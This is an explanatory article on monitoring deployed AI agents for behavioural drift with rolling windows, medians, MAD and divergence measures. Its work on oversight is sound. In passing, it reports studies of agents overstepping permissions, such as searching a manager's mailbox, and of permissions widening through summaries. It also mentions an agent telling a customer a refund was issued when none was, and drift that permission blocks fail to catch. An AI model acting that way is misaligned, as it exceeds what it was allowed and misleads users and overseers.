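# Detecting behavioural drift in deployed AI agents with rolling time windows and robust statistics

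## What behavioural drift in a deployed agent is

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out tasks in several steps. Companies keep agents in service for months, and in that time an agent's behaviour can change without anyone intending it. It may start to skip a check, pass more work to human staff, or take twice as many steps to do the same job. A lasting change of this kind is called behavioural drift. One way to detect it is to summarise the agent's work over the last 24 hours, 7 days and 30 days, compare the summaries, and raise an alert when they differ by more than ordinary noise. The summaries use the median (the middle value) and a matching measure of spread, the median absolute deviation (MAD), because a few extreme cases hardly change either.

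An online shop might run a customer-support agent whose language model can call four tools, which look up orders, search the shop's policy documents, issue refunds and hand conversations to staff. A customer writes that her kettle arrived cracked. The model calls the order lookup and receives the record. It then searches the policy documents and gets back the passage on damaged goods. Finally, it calls the refund tool, receives a confirmation and writes a reply. The whole conversation is one session, and the ordered sequence of model calls, tool calls and results is the session's trajectory.

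A trajectory is also called a "transcript" or a "trace". An Anthropic engineering article on evaluating agents uses all three terms for the same complete record, and OpenAI's *Trace grading* uses "trace" for the log of decisions, tool calls and reasoning steps. Anthropic also distinguishes the record from the outcome. This distinction matters because the agent may tell the customer that her money is on its way when the payment system shows no refund.

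Behavioural drift is a lasting change in how an agent acts on comparable tasks, measured across sessions over time. Suppose that in May the support agent searched the policy documents before nearly every refund, and in June it does so before only half of them. Most customers would not notice. Mirza's *Agentic drift*, a page that promotes IBM's testing framework, gives a similar invented example in which, after a model update, an agent that plans fibre-optic routes starts to skip the check that two routes are really separate. Its answers come faster, and anyone who read only those answers would miss the change.

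Some definitions are narrower. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) defines drift as progressive degradation that occurs without any change to the model's parameters. This is hard for a company using a vendor's model to apply, because it cannot see the parameters and cannot know before looking whether a change is for the worse. The company can apply the wider definition using only its own logs.

### What does not count as drift

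Any test for drift has to look past ordinary variation in an agent's behaviour. Any busy agent will have some odd sessions. For example, a wholesale buyer might paste in forty order numbers one afternoon, leading a support agent to make sixty tool calls, and the next day everything is back to normal. Results also vary between identical requests. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 over two weeks and recorded the log probabilities that came back (the logarithms of the chances the model gives to each possible next piece of text). The values varied around a steady average, partly because of other requests the server was handling at the same moment and partly because of differences between machines.

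A change in what users ask for is harder to tell from drift. Suppose an agent makes one tool call to answer an order-status question and three to process a refund. In November, 80% of sessions are status questions and 20% are refunds, so the mean is 1.4 calls and the median is 1. In January, people return presents and refunds rise to 60% of sessions, which raises the mean to 2.2 and the median to 3. The agent still handles each kind of request exactly as before. Only the task mix has changed, meaning the proportions of different kinds of task that the agent receives. This is why the definition of drift is limited to comparable tasks. Robust statistics alone don't correct for a change in task mix, and in this example the median rose by 2 calls while the mean rose by only 0.8.

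Writers on machine learning use the terms data drift and concept drift, which only partly overlap with behavioural drift. TechTarget's *How leaders can spot AI drift before it hurts the business* gives the example of a support chatbot that once handled up to 70% of queries alone and now passes almost 50% to staff because the product range has changed. The article calls this data drift, meaning that the incoming data no longer resemble the training data. Concept drift means that the right answer to the same input has changed. If a shop cuts its refund period from 30 days to 14 and its agent still grants refunds at 25 days, a monitor that watches behaviour would not detect the error, because the agent's behaviour has not changed.

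Several recent papers use "drift" for something that happens inside one session:

- Persona drift, in *ContextEcho* (2026), is the loss of a model's trained assistant manner over a long coding session. Compaction, the automatic shortening of a long history, did not reliably reset it. In *Nautilus Compass* (2026) the same term covers an assistant that gradually loses hold of rules the user set earlier.
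- Constraint drift, for Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, is a safety rule losing its force as work passes through summaries, tools and other agents. Permission to read a file turns into permission to edit it.
- Authorization drift, for Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, is an agent overstepping its permissions with no attacker involved. Asked to draft a follow-up email from a contact record, it also searches a manager's mailbox.

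Cao and colleagues built tasks that each contained a tempting shortcut, and the more capable models overstepped in 43% to 61% of runs. An agent that overstepped at the same rate every week would have a serious fault but no behavioural drift. A rise in its overstepping rate from 5% to 15% within a month would be behavioural drift. Drift in one sense can also contribute to drift in the other. When conversations grow longer from month to month, problems that occur late in a session become more frequent.

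### Causes, and the pattern each leaves over time

A new model or prompt tends to cause a step, a sudden and lasting change in behaviour. For example, on 16 April 2026 Anthropic added a line to the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation) of its coding agent, Claude Code, to make the model less wordy. According to InfoQ (2026), weeks of internal testing had shown no regression, and only broader tests afterwards showed a 3% drop in quality. Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

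The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* recounts two changes that came before that step. The company lowered the default reasoning effort on 4 March and shipped a caching change that contained a bug on 26 March. Each change affected a different slice of traffic on a different schedule, and Anthropic writes that the combined effect looked like broad, inconsistent degradation, at first hard to tell from normal variation in user feedback. An abrupt change can therefore look gradual in the totals, as when a new version reaches 10% of users on Monday and all of them by Friday.

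Overall averages can also hide a step change when a newer model does better in aggregate but worse on particular tasks. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reviews earlier research on these "negative flips". For example, a shop's agent might improve at everything except refunds.

The vendor can also change the model behind an unchanged name, causing a step that the shop's own records do not explain. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) call a change a "silent update" if it materially affects what users see and the provider does not publicly disclose it. The vendor may change the weights, the system prompt, the safety filters, the document retrieval, or the routing that picks which model answers. DeepSeek kept the identifier deepseek-chat through ten releases in nineteen months. It published release notes, so these updates were not strictly silent, but a customer who relied on the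 name alone would have had no warning. Only two of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined publish a central list of which dated version each general name currently points to.

Chauvin and colleagues queried 189 model endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes of this kind, a little under one per endpoint per year. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. No provider confirmed a specific change, though one replied that it makes changes regularly. The test can detect a single step of further training, and a shift that small might not affect how a support agent acts, so the 37 suspected changes are best read as occasions when drift could have begun.

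Accumulating memory and ageing documents tend to produce a ramp, a slow and steady change in the agent's behaviour. Rath proposes that old, irrelevant material crowds the agent's context, and that the agent's earlier outputs return as inputs, so one wordy reply becomes the pattern for the next. This is plausible for a support agent that keeps notes on past conversations, but Rath's evidence comes from simulated workflows rather than deployed agents. Documents cause a ramp when, for example, a shop keeps adding products that last year's handbook does not cover, so the share of questions the agent cannot answer gradually rises.

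A changing user population can shift the measurements suddenly, as when the shop opens in a second country, or gradually, as when its customers grow older over two years. Strictly, this is a change in task mix, which moves the measurements even if the agent behaves as before. It becomes drift when the new users alter something the agent carries between sessions, such as its stored notes.

The pattern of drift narrows down the possible causes but does not identify which one is responsible. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, followed an interviewing agent whose behaviour changed in a few steps, one of which had no corresponding entry in the change log.

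### Two meanings of "trajectory"

Cao and colleagues define a trajectory as the ordered list of actions in one run, (a₁, …, aₙ). Rath also uses the word for how a stability index changes over hundreds of interactions. It is safer to reserve "trajectory" for the steps within a session and to call a measurement's change over weeks its "path".

The method combines the two. It reduces each session's trajectory to a few numbers and orders them by date. The cracked-kettle session becomes "three tool calls, 41 seconds, 12 June", one point among thousands, and drift would appear as a change in these points over the summer. This reduction loses much of the detail. Two sessions with three tool calls each may have used quite different tools, so what the method can detect depends heavily on which numbers one keeps.

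### The method in five steps

1. Measure each session. Turn its trajectory into a handful of numbers, such as the count of tool calls, the handling time and the length of the reply.
2. Summarise each window. A rolling window is a period of fixed length that always ends now. For every measurement, take the median over all sessions in the last 24 hours, then over the last 7 days, then over the last 30.
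3. Compare the windows. The longer one serves as the baseline, the past behaviour against which one compares current behaviour.
4. Divide the difference by normal noise, meaning the scatter that the measurement shows when nothing has changed. Say the median handling time is 52 seconds over the last day and 40 over the last 30 days. If this figure usually scatters by about 3 seconds, the gap is four times normal noise. If it usually scatters by 12, the gap is nothing out of the ordinary.
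5. Raise an alert when the result passes a limit that the operator set beforehand.

A baseline can also stay frozen at a known period, such as the first month after launch. Gradual changes in the agent's behaviour cannot shift this fixed reference.

No published study appears to have tested this exact combination of windows and statistics on agents. Chauvin and colleagues ran the closest equivalent, a monitor that compared two adjacent windows of 24 hourly samples. It flagged a change only when the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its own recent average and also large in absolute terms. The logic is the same, but the monitor used means and standard deviations instead of medians and MADs, and log probabilities instead of sessions. Rath's simulation compared rolling windows of 50 interactions with a fixed reference, the workflow's first 20 interactions.

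### What an alert means

A false alarm is an alert raised when behaviour has not changed beyond normal variation. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses a simpler definition, in which a false positive is a detection made when the model's parameters have not changed. For agent behaviour, someone has to judge how much variation is normal, because two weeks of real work are never identical. Some false alarms arise by chance, and a higher alert limit reduces them. Others come from changes in the task mix, like the January refunds above, and a limit high enough to prevent those would also miss real changes of the same size.

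An alert can correctly detect drift that is an improvement. Zhang and Esposito's interviewing agent got better over the months they watched it. A support agent that settles refunds in fewer steps after an update may have stopped repeating a lookup, or it may have stopped reading the policy, and the step count would be the same in both cases.

For this reason an alert should start an investigation, as Chauvin and colleagues intend theirs to. Someone checks the change log and the vendor's release notes, splits the figures by kind of task, and reads a few trajectories from before and after the change. TechTarget recommends that some thresholds trigger action directly, such as pausing a rollout once staff override 30% of the system's outputs. That makes sense for a figure that measures harm fairly directly. But a gap between two medians shows only that the figures differ, so rolling back the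 model whenever a gap appeared would undo improvements as well as faults.

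## Turning agent sessions into measurements

Session logs offer five kinds of measurement, and each suits a different summary.

| Kind | What one session contributes | Summary for a window |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | A number, such as 3 tool calls or 41 seconds | Median and MAD |
| Rate | Yes or no, such as whether the agent handed over to staff | Percentage of sessions |
| Tool mix | A count for each tool | Each tool's share, compared by Jensen-Shannon divergence |
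| Order of steps | A sequence of tool names | Edit distance from a reference sequence |
| Quality | A mark from a person or a model | Percentage below a pass mark |

### Amounts

A few huge sessions usually dominate the totals for tool calls, tokens, duration and cost. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) covers 4,265 sessions in which 43 developers used a coding agent, either Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. The mean cost per session was $9.70 and the median was $0.61. The mean number of tool calls was 101 and the median was 25. Here the median describes an ordinary session better than the mean, which mostly reflects the very long ones.

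The median can also stay the same while the longest sessions change. Anthropic found that the median Claude Code turn stayed around 45 seconds for months, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. An operator who worries about runaway sessions therefore needs to track a high percentile as well.

Each amount needs an exact definition. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. *FlowPlan* (2026) adds up four token counts: fresh input, input written to a cache, input read from the cache, and output. Cached input costs roughly a tenth as much as fresh input, so the token count and the cost can move in opposite directions. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites an experiment in which removing 38.4% of the tokens in tool results raised the cost by 6.8%, because the agent took extra turns to work out what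 was missing and read it again.

A session's duration depends on the speed of its tools as well as on the agent. In the data from Zhu and colleagues, calls of over a minute were 4% of tool calls but took 85% of tool time. If the shop's order database slows down, handling times will rise even if the agent acts as before. The coding sessions also varied in how many requests they contained, with a median of one and a mean of nine, so tool calls per request may be a fairer measure than tool calls per session.

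Even with all this fixed, amounts are noisy. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 500 programming problems, running each model four times on each problem. The most expensive of the four runs typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another on the same problem. In the expensive runs, agents went back to view and edit the same files more often, so counting repeated calls can help explain a rise in tokens.

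### Why the median fails for rates and marks

For a rate, each session contributes only a 0 or a 1. Suppose the support agent hands 8% of its conversations to staff. More than half the values are 0, so the median is 0, and the MAD is also 0 because most values equal the median. If the rate rises to 30%, both are still 0, and neither would change until about half of all conversations went to staff. The method's fourth step also divides by the MAD, which is impossible when the MAD is 0.

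The percentage itself works much better. If the true rate is 8%, the rate observed in 400 independent sessions varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 1.4 percentage points (the square root of 0.08 × 0.92 / 400), so a rise to 30% would be unmistakable. An operator can also calculate the rate for each day, since daily rates have a useful median and MAD.

Each rate needs a stated denominator. One failed call in a session of sixty calls is an error rate of 1.7% per call, but 100% per session. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends tracking several rates and counts, including escalations, completed tasks and reasoning iterations. It argues that subtle drift appears in these before it appears in response times or error rates.

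Marks on a short scale have a similar problem. Suppose reviewers mark replies from 1 to 5. In one month, 60% of replies get a 5 and 5% get a 1 or 2. The next month, 55% get a 5 and 20% get a 1 or 2. The share of replies marked 1 or 2 has quadrupled, yet the median is 5 and the MAD is 0 in both months. Tracking that share would show the change. A mark out of 100 that varies widely can be treated as an amount.

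The judge can change as well as the agent. Human reviewers differ from one another, and *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) warns that model judges have their own reliability problems. If a vendor updates the judging model, marks may fall even though the agent's replies are as good as before. One precaution is to have the judge periodically re-mark a fixed set of old sessions.

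### The mix of tools

Tools have no natural order, so there is no such thing as the median of "search", "read" and "write". What one can compare is each tool's share of all calls. Jensen-Shannon divergence turns the difference between two sets of shares into a single number. It first averages the two sets, then measures how far each set lies from that average, and finally takes the mean of the two results:

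JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ / mᵢ), where mᵢ = (pᵢ + qᵢ) / 2

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of tool i in the two periods, and a tool with a share of zero in one period adds nothing to that period's sum. With base-2 logarithms, the result is in bits and ranges from 0, when the shares are identical, to 1, when the two periods have no tool in common. A tool that appears for the first time doesn't cause division by zero, because its average share across the two periods is above zero.

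Suppose an agent's calls move from 60% search, 30% read and 10% write to 45%, 30% and 25%.

1. The average shares are 52.5%, 30% and 17.5%.
2. The old shares lie 0.60 × log₂(0.60/0.525) + 0.10 × log₂(0.10/0.175) = 0.116 − 0.081 = 0.035 bits from the average. Read contributes nothing because its share has not changed.
3. The new shares lie 0.45 × log₂(0.45/0.525) + 0.25 × log₂(0.25/0.175) = −0.100 + 0.129 = 0.029 bits from it.
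4. The mean of the two is about 0.03 bits.

That looks small on a scale from 0 to 1, but the agent now writes two and a half times as often. A move from 60/30/10 to 40/50/10 also gives about 0.03 bits, even though the share of writes has not changed. The divergence treats every tool alike, whereas a shop cares far more about a refund than a search.

Rare tools have even less influence. If a tool goes from 1% to 3% of calls and the others shrink in proportion, the divergence is only 0.004 bits. Rarely used tools are common. In the sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected, over 80 distinct tools appeared, but the top three made up more than 80% of calls. Any tool that can spend money, delete records or contact customers should therefore have its own rate, such as refunds per 100 sessions.

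Pooling all calls in a window gives a session with 1,438 calls (the 99th percentile in the same data) as much weight as 57 median sessions. Calculating the shares within each session and then averaging them gives every session equal weight. The design from the vendor Aurva that Mandal describes in *Runtime Intent Drift* also compares a session's shares with how much those shares normally vary between sessions. It uses Jensen-Shannon divergence for categories and the median and MAD for numbers, the same division as in the table above. So far Aurva has tested a prototype only on synthetic data.

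### The order of steps

Two sessions can use the same tools equally often but in a different sequence, and that difference can matter. In the cracked-kettle session, the agent looked up the order, searched the policy, issued the refund and replied. If it had issued the refund before searching the policy, the tool mix would have been the same, and the divergence between the two mixes would be 0.

Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, does register the difference. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other. Moving the policy search to after the refund takes two edits, a deletion and an insertion. Dividing by the length of the longer sequence, four steps, gives 0.5. Skipping the policy search takes one edit and gives 0.25. The distance is therefore smaller for an agent that never checks the policy than for one that checks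 it late, so it does not measure how serious a change is.

In *Consistency as a Testable Property*, a working paper from the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore, Raj, Krishna and colleagues (June 2026) split an agent's inconsistency into composition (which actions it takes) and ordering (their sequence). They ran two agents on standard tasks and on altered versions that should have had the same solution. In one alteration, a bug-fixing agent had to fetch the bug description from an issue tracker instead of reading it in the prompt. On a scale where 1 means identical behaviour, the agent built on the model Kimi-K2 scored 0.931 for composition and 0.549 for ordering, and it solved only about 25% of the tasks. Another alteration required output in XML, a data format that the agent kept getting wrong. It then scored 0.601 for composition and 0.571 for ordering, and solved almost nothing.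 The first result suggests that the agent used its usual tools in a different sequence, and the second suggests that its whole approach broke down.

Edit distance depends on which tools the agent uses and how many steps it takes, as well as on the order of those steps. If the support agent goes through its four steps twice, the tool mix is unchanged but the distance is 4/8, or 0.5. A high composition score with a low ordering score can therefore result from longer sessions, so analysts should check the number of steps before concluding that the order has changed. The composition score uses Jensen-Shannon distance, the square root of the divergence, which would turn the 0.03 in the example above into 0.18. Distance and divergence values should therefore not be plotted on the same chart.

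The order of an agent's actions varies a good deal even when nothing has changed. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each task in two benchmarks and found that the types of action were much more consistent across runs than their sequence. An alert on order therefore has to allow for more normal variation than an alert on tool mix. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) points out that order still matters because it determines what state an interrupted agent leaves behind. For example, an agent that stops after the refund but before the policy search has already paid out. The same compendium describes Rath's Agent Stability Index, which includes tool sequencing among its twelve dimensions.

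### One number per session

Edit distance is much easier to monitor when every session is compared with the same reference trajectory. For refunds, the reference could be a sequence the shop has approved or a typical session from the month after launch. Each new refund session then has a single number, its distance from the reference.

Suppose the reference has four steps and seven refund sessions lie at distances of 0, 0.20, 0.25, 0.25, 0.33, 0.40 and 0.90 from it. The median is 0.25. The sessions' distances from that median are 0, 0, 0.05, 0.08, 0.15, 0.25 and 0.65, so the MAD is 0.08. The last session, at 0.90, made forty calls but barely affects either figure. If the median rises to 0.50 a month later, the typical refund session has moved well away from the reference. Very short trajectories are a problem because if more than half the sessions match the reference exactly, both the median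 and the MAD are 0. The share of sessions that depart from the reference is then the better summary.

In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) used distances of this kind to predict whether an agent had succeeded. They recorded one reference run per task, sampled three more runs, and measured how closely these matched the reference in tool mix, order and other respects. Agreement often helped to predict success, but no method worked reliably for every model and kind of task. They also note that comparing types of action ignores the arguments passed to tools and can penalise a valid alternative. For example, if the support agent learns to answer a refund request without a redundant lookup, its distance from the reference goes up.

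Their alternative is to have a language model read two trajectories and decide whether they reach the same outcome. This was among the best of their agreement measures, but it needs a model call for each comparison. It can also miss a change in behaviour that doesn't affect the outcome, such as skipping a policy check on a refund that was allowed anyway.

Different changes can also produce the same distance. Replacing the policy search with another order lookup gives a distance of 0.25, and so does dropping the search. If the agent switched from one habit to the other, the median distance would not change. The distance therefore works best alongside the tool mix and the rates for sensitive tools.

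### Why blocked actions are not enough

Many companies already count the actions that their permission system blocks. *From Admission to Invariants* (Fernandez, 2026) argues that a count of zero does not show that an agent's behaviour has stayed the same. An agent could match the behaviour the company approved, or move far from it, while taking only permitted actions. The blocking record would be identical in both cases, so any calculation that uses only this record would give the same result for both.

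The argument assumes that the permission system checks each action separately against fixed rules, such as a list of forbidden tools, and that approved behaviour is a property of the whole history, such as the proportion of calls that go to each tool. Fernandez proposes to measure drift directly against a snapshot of behaviour taken when the company approved the agent, and assumes that this snapshot never changes. The guarantee on how soon this method detects drift also assumes that the drift is gradual.

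Fernandez writes that every practical enforcement system known to the author satisfies the first assumption. This claim seems too strong, since a limit of twenty refunds an hour depends on earlier actions. But that limit would still miss a rise from five refunds an hour to fifteen.

A simulation of 300 steps illustrates the point. The agent has six tools, two of them safe, two of moderate risk and two risky, and from step 50 it gradually shifts towards the moderate ones:

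| | First 50 steps | Last 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Safe tools | 72% | 26% |
| Moderate-risk tools | 20% | 70% |
| Risky tools | 8% | 4% |
| Blocked actions | 0 | 0 |
| Divergence from the snapshot | 0.15 | 0.24 |

Fernandez's full drift score combines the tool mix, the average risk of the tools and the depth of delegation (how far the agent passes work on to other agents). It crossed its alert limit at step 256, about 200 steps after the drift began. The divergence was already 0.15 in the first 50 steps, before the drift began, so an operator has to learn the normal level of such a score from quiet periods rather than assume it is zero.

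The blocked row could only contain zeros because the six tools available to the simulated agent did not include the two forbidden ones. The simulation therefore illustrates how an agent can drift without being blocked, but it does not measure how often real agents do so. A live agent that moves towards riskier tools might well be blocked more often, so a rise in blocked actions is worth investigating. However, a count that stays at zero is weak evidence that behaviour is stable.

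### What the logs must contain

All of these measurements depend on a few fields that are easy to record at the time and hard to reconstruct later.

- **Task type.** Without it, a January rush of refunds looks like drift. If a model assigns the types, its version belongs in the log too.
- **Model version.** Bai and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5 on the same tasks, so a change of model can shift every amount at once. The log should hold both the model that the company requested and the model that the vendor reports as having answered.
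- **Prompt version.** A single added line can change behaviour, as it did in Claude Code in April 2026. The version should cover tool descriptions as well as the system prompt.
- **Timestamps.** Each step needs one, and sessions should count towards the window in which they end. If they count by start time, the last 24 hours will lack the long sessions that are still running, and the agent will seem to have become faster.

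Zhu and colleagues found that Claude Code and Codex by default record the model, the time of each event, token use, and every tool call with its arguments and result. The fields the researchers list do not include task type or prompt version, so a company would probably have to add these itself.

OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, defines common names for many of the fields. According to OpenObserve, a vendor of monitoring software, these include separate fields for the requested and the responding model. OpenTelemetry also has fields for the name, score and label of a quality evaluation. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* still lists the agent part of the standard as "Development", so names may change, and a search for an old name would then miss data recorded under the new one.

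Tool arguments are harder to handle. A $5 refund and a $500 refund count as the same action in a tool mix or an edit distance, and Raj and colleagues conclude from their results that trajectory measures need this detail. Arguments often contain personal data, so the shop could log the refund amount but leave out the customer's name and message. Identifiers also need to be standardised before they are counted, because otherwise every new customer would look like new behaviour. Mandal does this by replacing the customer and order numbers in a web address with placeholders.

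A report should show missing data as missing, not as zero. If the refund tool stops writing to the log and the report counts this as zero refunds, the agent will appear to have changed sharply. Mandal's design marks such a measurement as incomplete and leaves it out of the comparison until the data return.

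## Why the median and MAD are preferred, and where they fail

Suppose eleven sessions of the support agent contain 8, 9, 9, 10, 10, 11, 11, 12, 12, 13 and 90 tool calls. Ten customers had ordinary questions and the eleventh was a wholesale buyer. An operator can describe the list with the mean and standard deviation, or with the median and MAD:

- The mean is the sum of the values divided by how many there are, 195/11 = 17.7.
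- The standard deviation measures how widely the values scatter around the mean. Add up the squared distances from the mean, divide by one less than the number of values, and take the square root. This gives √(5,768/10) = 24.0.
- The median is the sixth of the eleven values, 11.
- The MAD is the median of the distances from the median. In order, the distances from 11 are 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3 and 79, so the MAD is 1.

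The mean does not represent any of these sessions, since ten had 13 calls or fewer and the other had 90. Without the wholesale buyer's session, the mean would be 10.5 and the standard deviation 1.6, so that one session made the standard deviation fifteen times larger. Removing it would change the median from 11 to 10.5 and the MAD from 1 to 1.5.

A new session then makes 20 calls, nearly twice the usual number. It is only (20 − 17.7)/24.0 = 0.1 standard deviations above the mean, which looks ordinary, but it is nine MADs above the median. To compare these two results, we have to convert MADs into standard deviations.

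### The robust z-score and its limit of 3.5

The conversion assumes that the data follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. By definition, half of all values lie within one MAD of the median. The bell curve is symmetric, so a quarter of the values lie more than one MAD above the median, which puts that point at the 75th percentile. On a normal curve the 75th percentile is 0.6745 standard deviations above the centre. The MAD is therefore 0.6745 standard deviations, and one standard deviation is 1/0.6745 = 1.4826 MADs. This gives the robust z-score of a value x:

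robust z = (x − median) / (1.4826 × MAD)

The session with 20 calls scores 9/1.4826 = 6.1.

The customary limit is 3.5. Iglewicz and Hoaglin (1993), in *How to Detect and Handle Outliers*, a booklet for quality-control engineers, suggest labelling any value beyond it as an outlier. They based this on simulating 10,000 samples of normally distributed data at each of three sample sizes. For samples of 40 values, a limit of 3.22 gave a false-label rate of 10%, and 3.60 gave 5%. The booklet describes these rates as shares of observations, but they must be shares of samples with at least one labelled value, because only about one normally distributed value in 800 lies more than 3.22 standard deviations from the centre.

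Larger samples produce more false labels. About one normal value in 2,150 lies beyond 3.5 standard deviations, so a window of 400 ordinary sessions would contain at least one such value about 17% of the time. That is acceptable for the booklet's purpose of picking out values for someone to investigate. A limit for the medians of whole windows has to be tuned separately.

A rule from a 1986 book by Frank Hampel and three co-authors sets nearly the same limit. It rejects values more than 5.2 MADs from the median, or about 3.5 scaled MADs (5.2/1.4826). Tommasini, Fusiello and colleagues used this rule in *Making Good Features Track Better* to discard badly tracked points in video. Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, calls the MAD the "median deviation" and presents it as the exact counterpart of the median. The software company SAS credits the measure to a 1974 paper by Hampel, although Carl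 Friedrich Gauss had described it in 1816.

The limit is still only a convention. The source code of hyperfine, a tool that times computer programs, cites the 1993 booklet but uses its own limit of 10 standard deviations.

### Masking

An extreme value lowers its own score by inflating the standard deviation. The session with 90 calls scores 53 by the median and MAD but only 3.01 by the mean and standard deviation of the eleven sessions. That is almost the highest score possible. Iglewicz and Hoaglin cite Shiffler's 1988 proof that no value in a sample of n can score above (n − 1)/√n, which is 3.02 for eleven values and 2.85 for ten. A monitor that flagged scores above 3 in samples of ten would never flag a session, however extreme.

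A short calculation shows why. Take n − 1 sessions that all have the value x, and one that has x + ny.

1. The mean is x + y.
2. The standard deviation is y√n.
3. The extreme session scores (ny − y)/(y√n) = (n − 1)/√n.

The y cancels, so a more extreme session does not get a higher score.

Several extreme values can also hide one another, which statisticians call masking. Iglewicz and Hoaglin give an example of ten numbers, eight of them between 2.1 and 2.6 and the other two 8.2 and 8.3. Scored by the mean and standard deviation, the two large numbers get only 1.87 and 1.91, too low to look unusual, but their robust scores are 25.9 and 26.3.

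Larger samples raise the maximum score a single value can reach, to about 20 for 400 sessions, but a group of outliers can still mask one another. If a share p of the values all lie at the same extreme point, none of them can score above √((1 − p)/p). When p is 10%, the maximum is 3 regardless of the number of sessions. Contamination on this scale is common in many fields. Hampel concluded that 5–10% wrong values was typical of real data, based on estimates that included 8–12% in a spot check of a clinic's records and 5–7% in readings of earthquake recordings.

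The ceiling applies only to values inside the sample. The new session with 20 calls was outside the sample, so its score had no ceiling, but the inflated standard deviation still reduced it to 0.1.

### How much contamination each summary can take

The breakdown point of a statistic is the share of bad values it can tolerate before they can push it arbitrarily far. It is zero for the mean and the standard deviation, because a single extreme value can make either of them arbitrarily large. It is about 50% for the median and the MAD, which is the highest meaningful figure because beyond it the bad values are the majority.

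In the eleven-session example, the exact limit is five sessions. If the five highest values all became 1,000,000, the sixth value, which is the median, would still be 11. If the sixth value also became 1,000,000, so would the median.

A high breakdown point guarantees only that the result stays within bounds. With five sessions at 1,000,000, the MAD rises from 1 to 3, so the session with 20 calls would score 2.0 instead of 6.1 and no longer stand out. An operator should not expect the method to work normally when 40% of baseline sessions are faulty.

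### The price on clean data

On clean normal data the median is less precise than the mean. Its standard error, the typical size of its chance variation from sample to sample, is approximately

1 / (2f√n)

where n is the number of sessions and f is the height of the distribution curve at the median. For a normal curve with standard deviation σ, f is 0.399/σ, so the standard error is 1.25σ/√n. The mean's is σ/√n. With 400 sessions that makes 0.063 standard deviations for the median and 0.050 for the mean.

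Statisticians express the loss of precision as efficiency, the ratio of the squared standard errors. The median's efficiency is 64%, so it needs about 1.6 times as many sessions as the mean for the same precision. The MAD's efficiency is 37%, so it needs about 2.7 times as many sessions as the standard deviation. This hardly matters for an agent with thousands of sessions a day, but it may delay the detection of a small change by days if the agent has only thirty.

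The mean and standard deviation quickly lose their advantage when the data are not quite normal. Hampel reports calculations by John Tukey, who mixed normal data with a few values from a normal curve three times as wide. With 10% of such values, the mean's efficiency fell to about 70%, and the median was then about as precise. The standard deviation loses its advantage with much less contamination. On pure normal data it is more precise than the mean deviation, the average distance from the mean, but fewer than two values in a thousand from the wider curve are enough to make the mean deviation more precise.

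Hampel also reanalysed ten measurements from 1905 that compared how much extra sleep two drugs gave. Textbooks had long used them as an example of normally distributed data, although one value, 4.6 hours, was far above the rest. The mean difference was 1.58 hours, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of plausible true values) from 0.70 to 2.46. The median was 1.30 hours, and its interval was slightly narrower, from 0.8 to 2.4, even though the median is considered inefficient.

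The best interval in that comparison, from 0.87 to 1.79, came from a trimmed mean, which drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. A mean that drops 6% at each end was more than about 95% efficient in all of Tukey's tests. But its breakdown point is only 6%, so the operator has to be fairly sure that extreme sessions will stay rare. The median doesn't require that guess, so it is a reasonable default for an unattended monitor.

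### When the MAD is zero

Like rates, counts that take few values can have a MAD of zero. Suppose that out of 100 order-status sessions, 60 make one tool call, 25 make two and 15 make three. The median is 1 and the MAD is 0. A program that divides by the MAD without checking for zero would give 40 normal sessions an infinite score.

There are several ways to avoid this:

- Track a rate instead, here the 40% of sessions with more than one call.
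- Set a floor, a minimum value for the spread. The natural choice is the smallest difference that would matter in practice, perhaps one tool call. A floor that is too high will hide small changes.
- Use a higher percentile of the distances from the median. In this example the 80th percentile is 1 call. On a normal curve 80% of values lie within 1.28 standard deviations of the centre, so the estimated standard deviation is 1/1.28 = 0.78 calls. The breakdown point falls from 50% to 20%.

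*Alternatives to the median absolute deviation* (Rousseeuw and Croux, 1993) proposes two other robust measures of spread, Sn and Qn, which may seem to avoid the MAD's failures. Sn is the median of each value's median distance to the others. Qn is roughly the lower quartile of the distances between all pairs of values. Each is multiplied by a constant so that it matches the standard deviation on normally distributed data.

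Like the MAD, the scale estimators Sn and Qn are zero whenever more than half the values are equal, because too many of the distances between values are zero. Their advantage is that they are more precise. On normal data, Sn has an efficiency of 58% and Qn of 82%, against 37% for the MAD, and both keep a breakdown point of 50%. *A note on detecting statistical outliers in psychophysical data* (Jones, 2019) compared eight ways to find outliers in simulated experiments on human perception. A rule based on Sn performed best. It was more sensitive than rules that count standard deviations from the mean, and more robust than rules based on percentiles. Agent sessions may differ from perception experiments, but an operator with few sessions has good reason to try Sn or Qn instead of the MAD.

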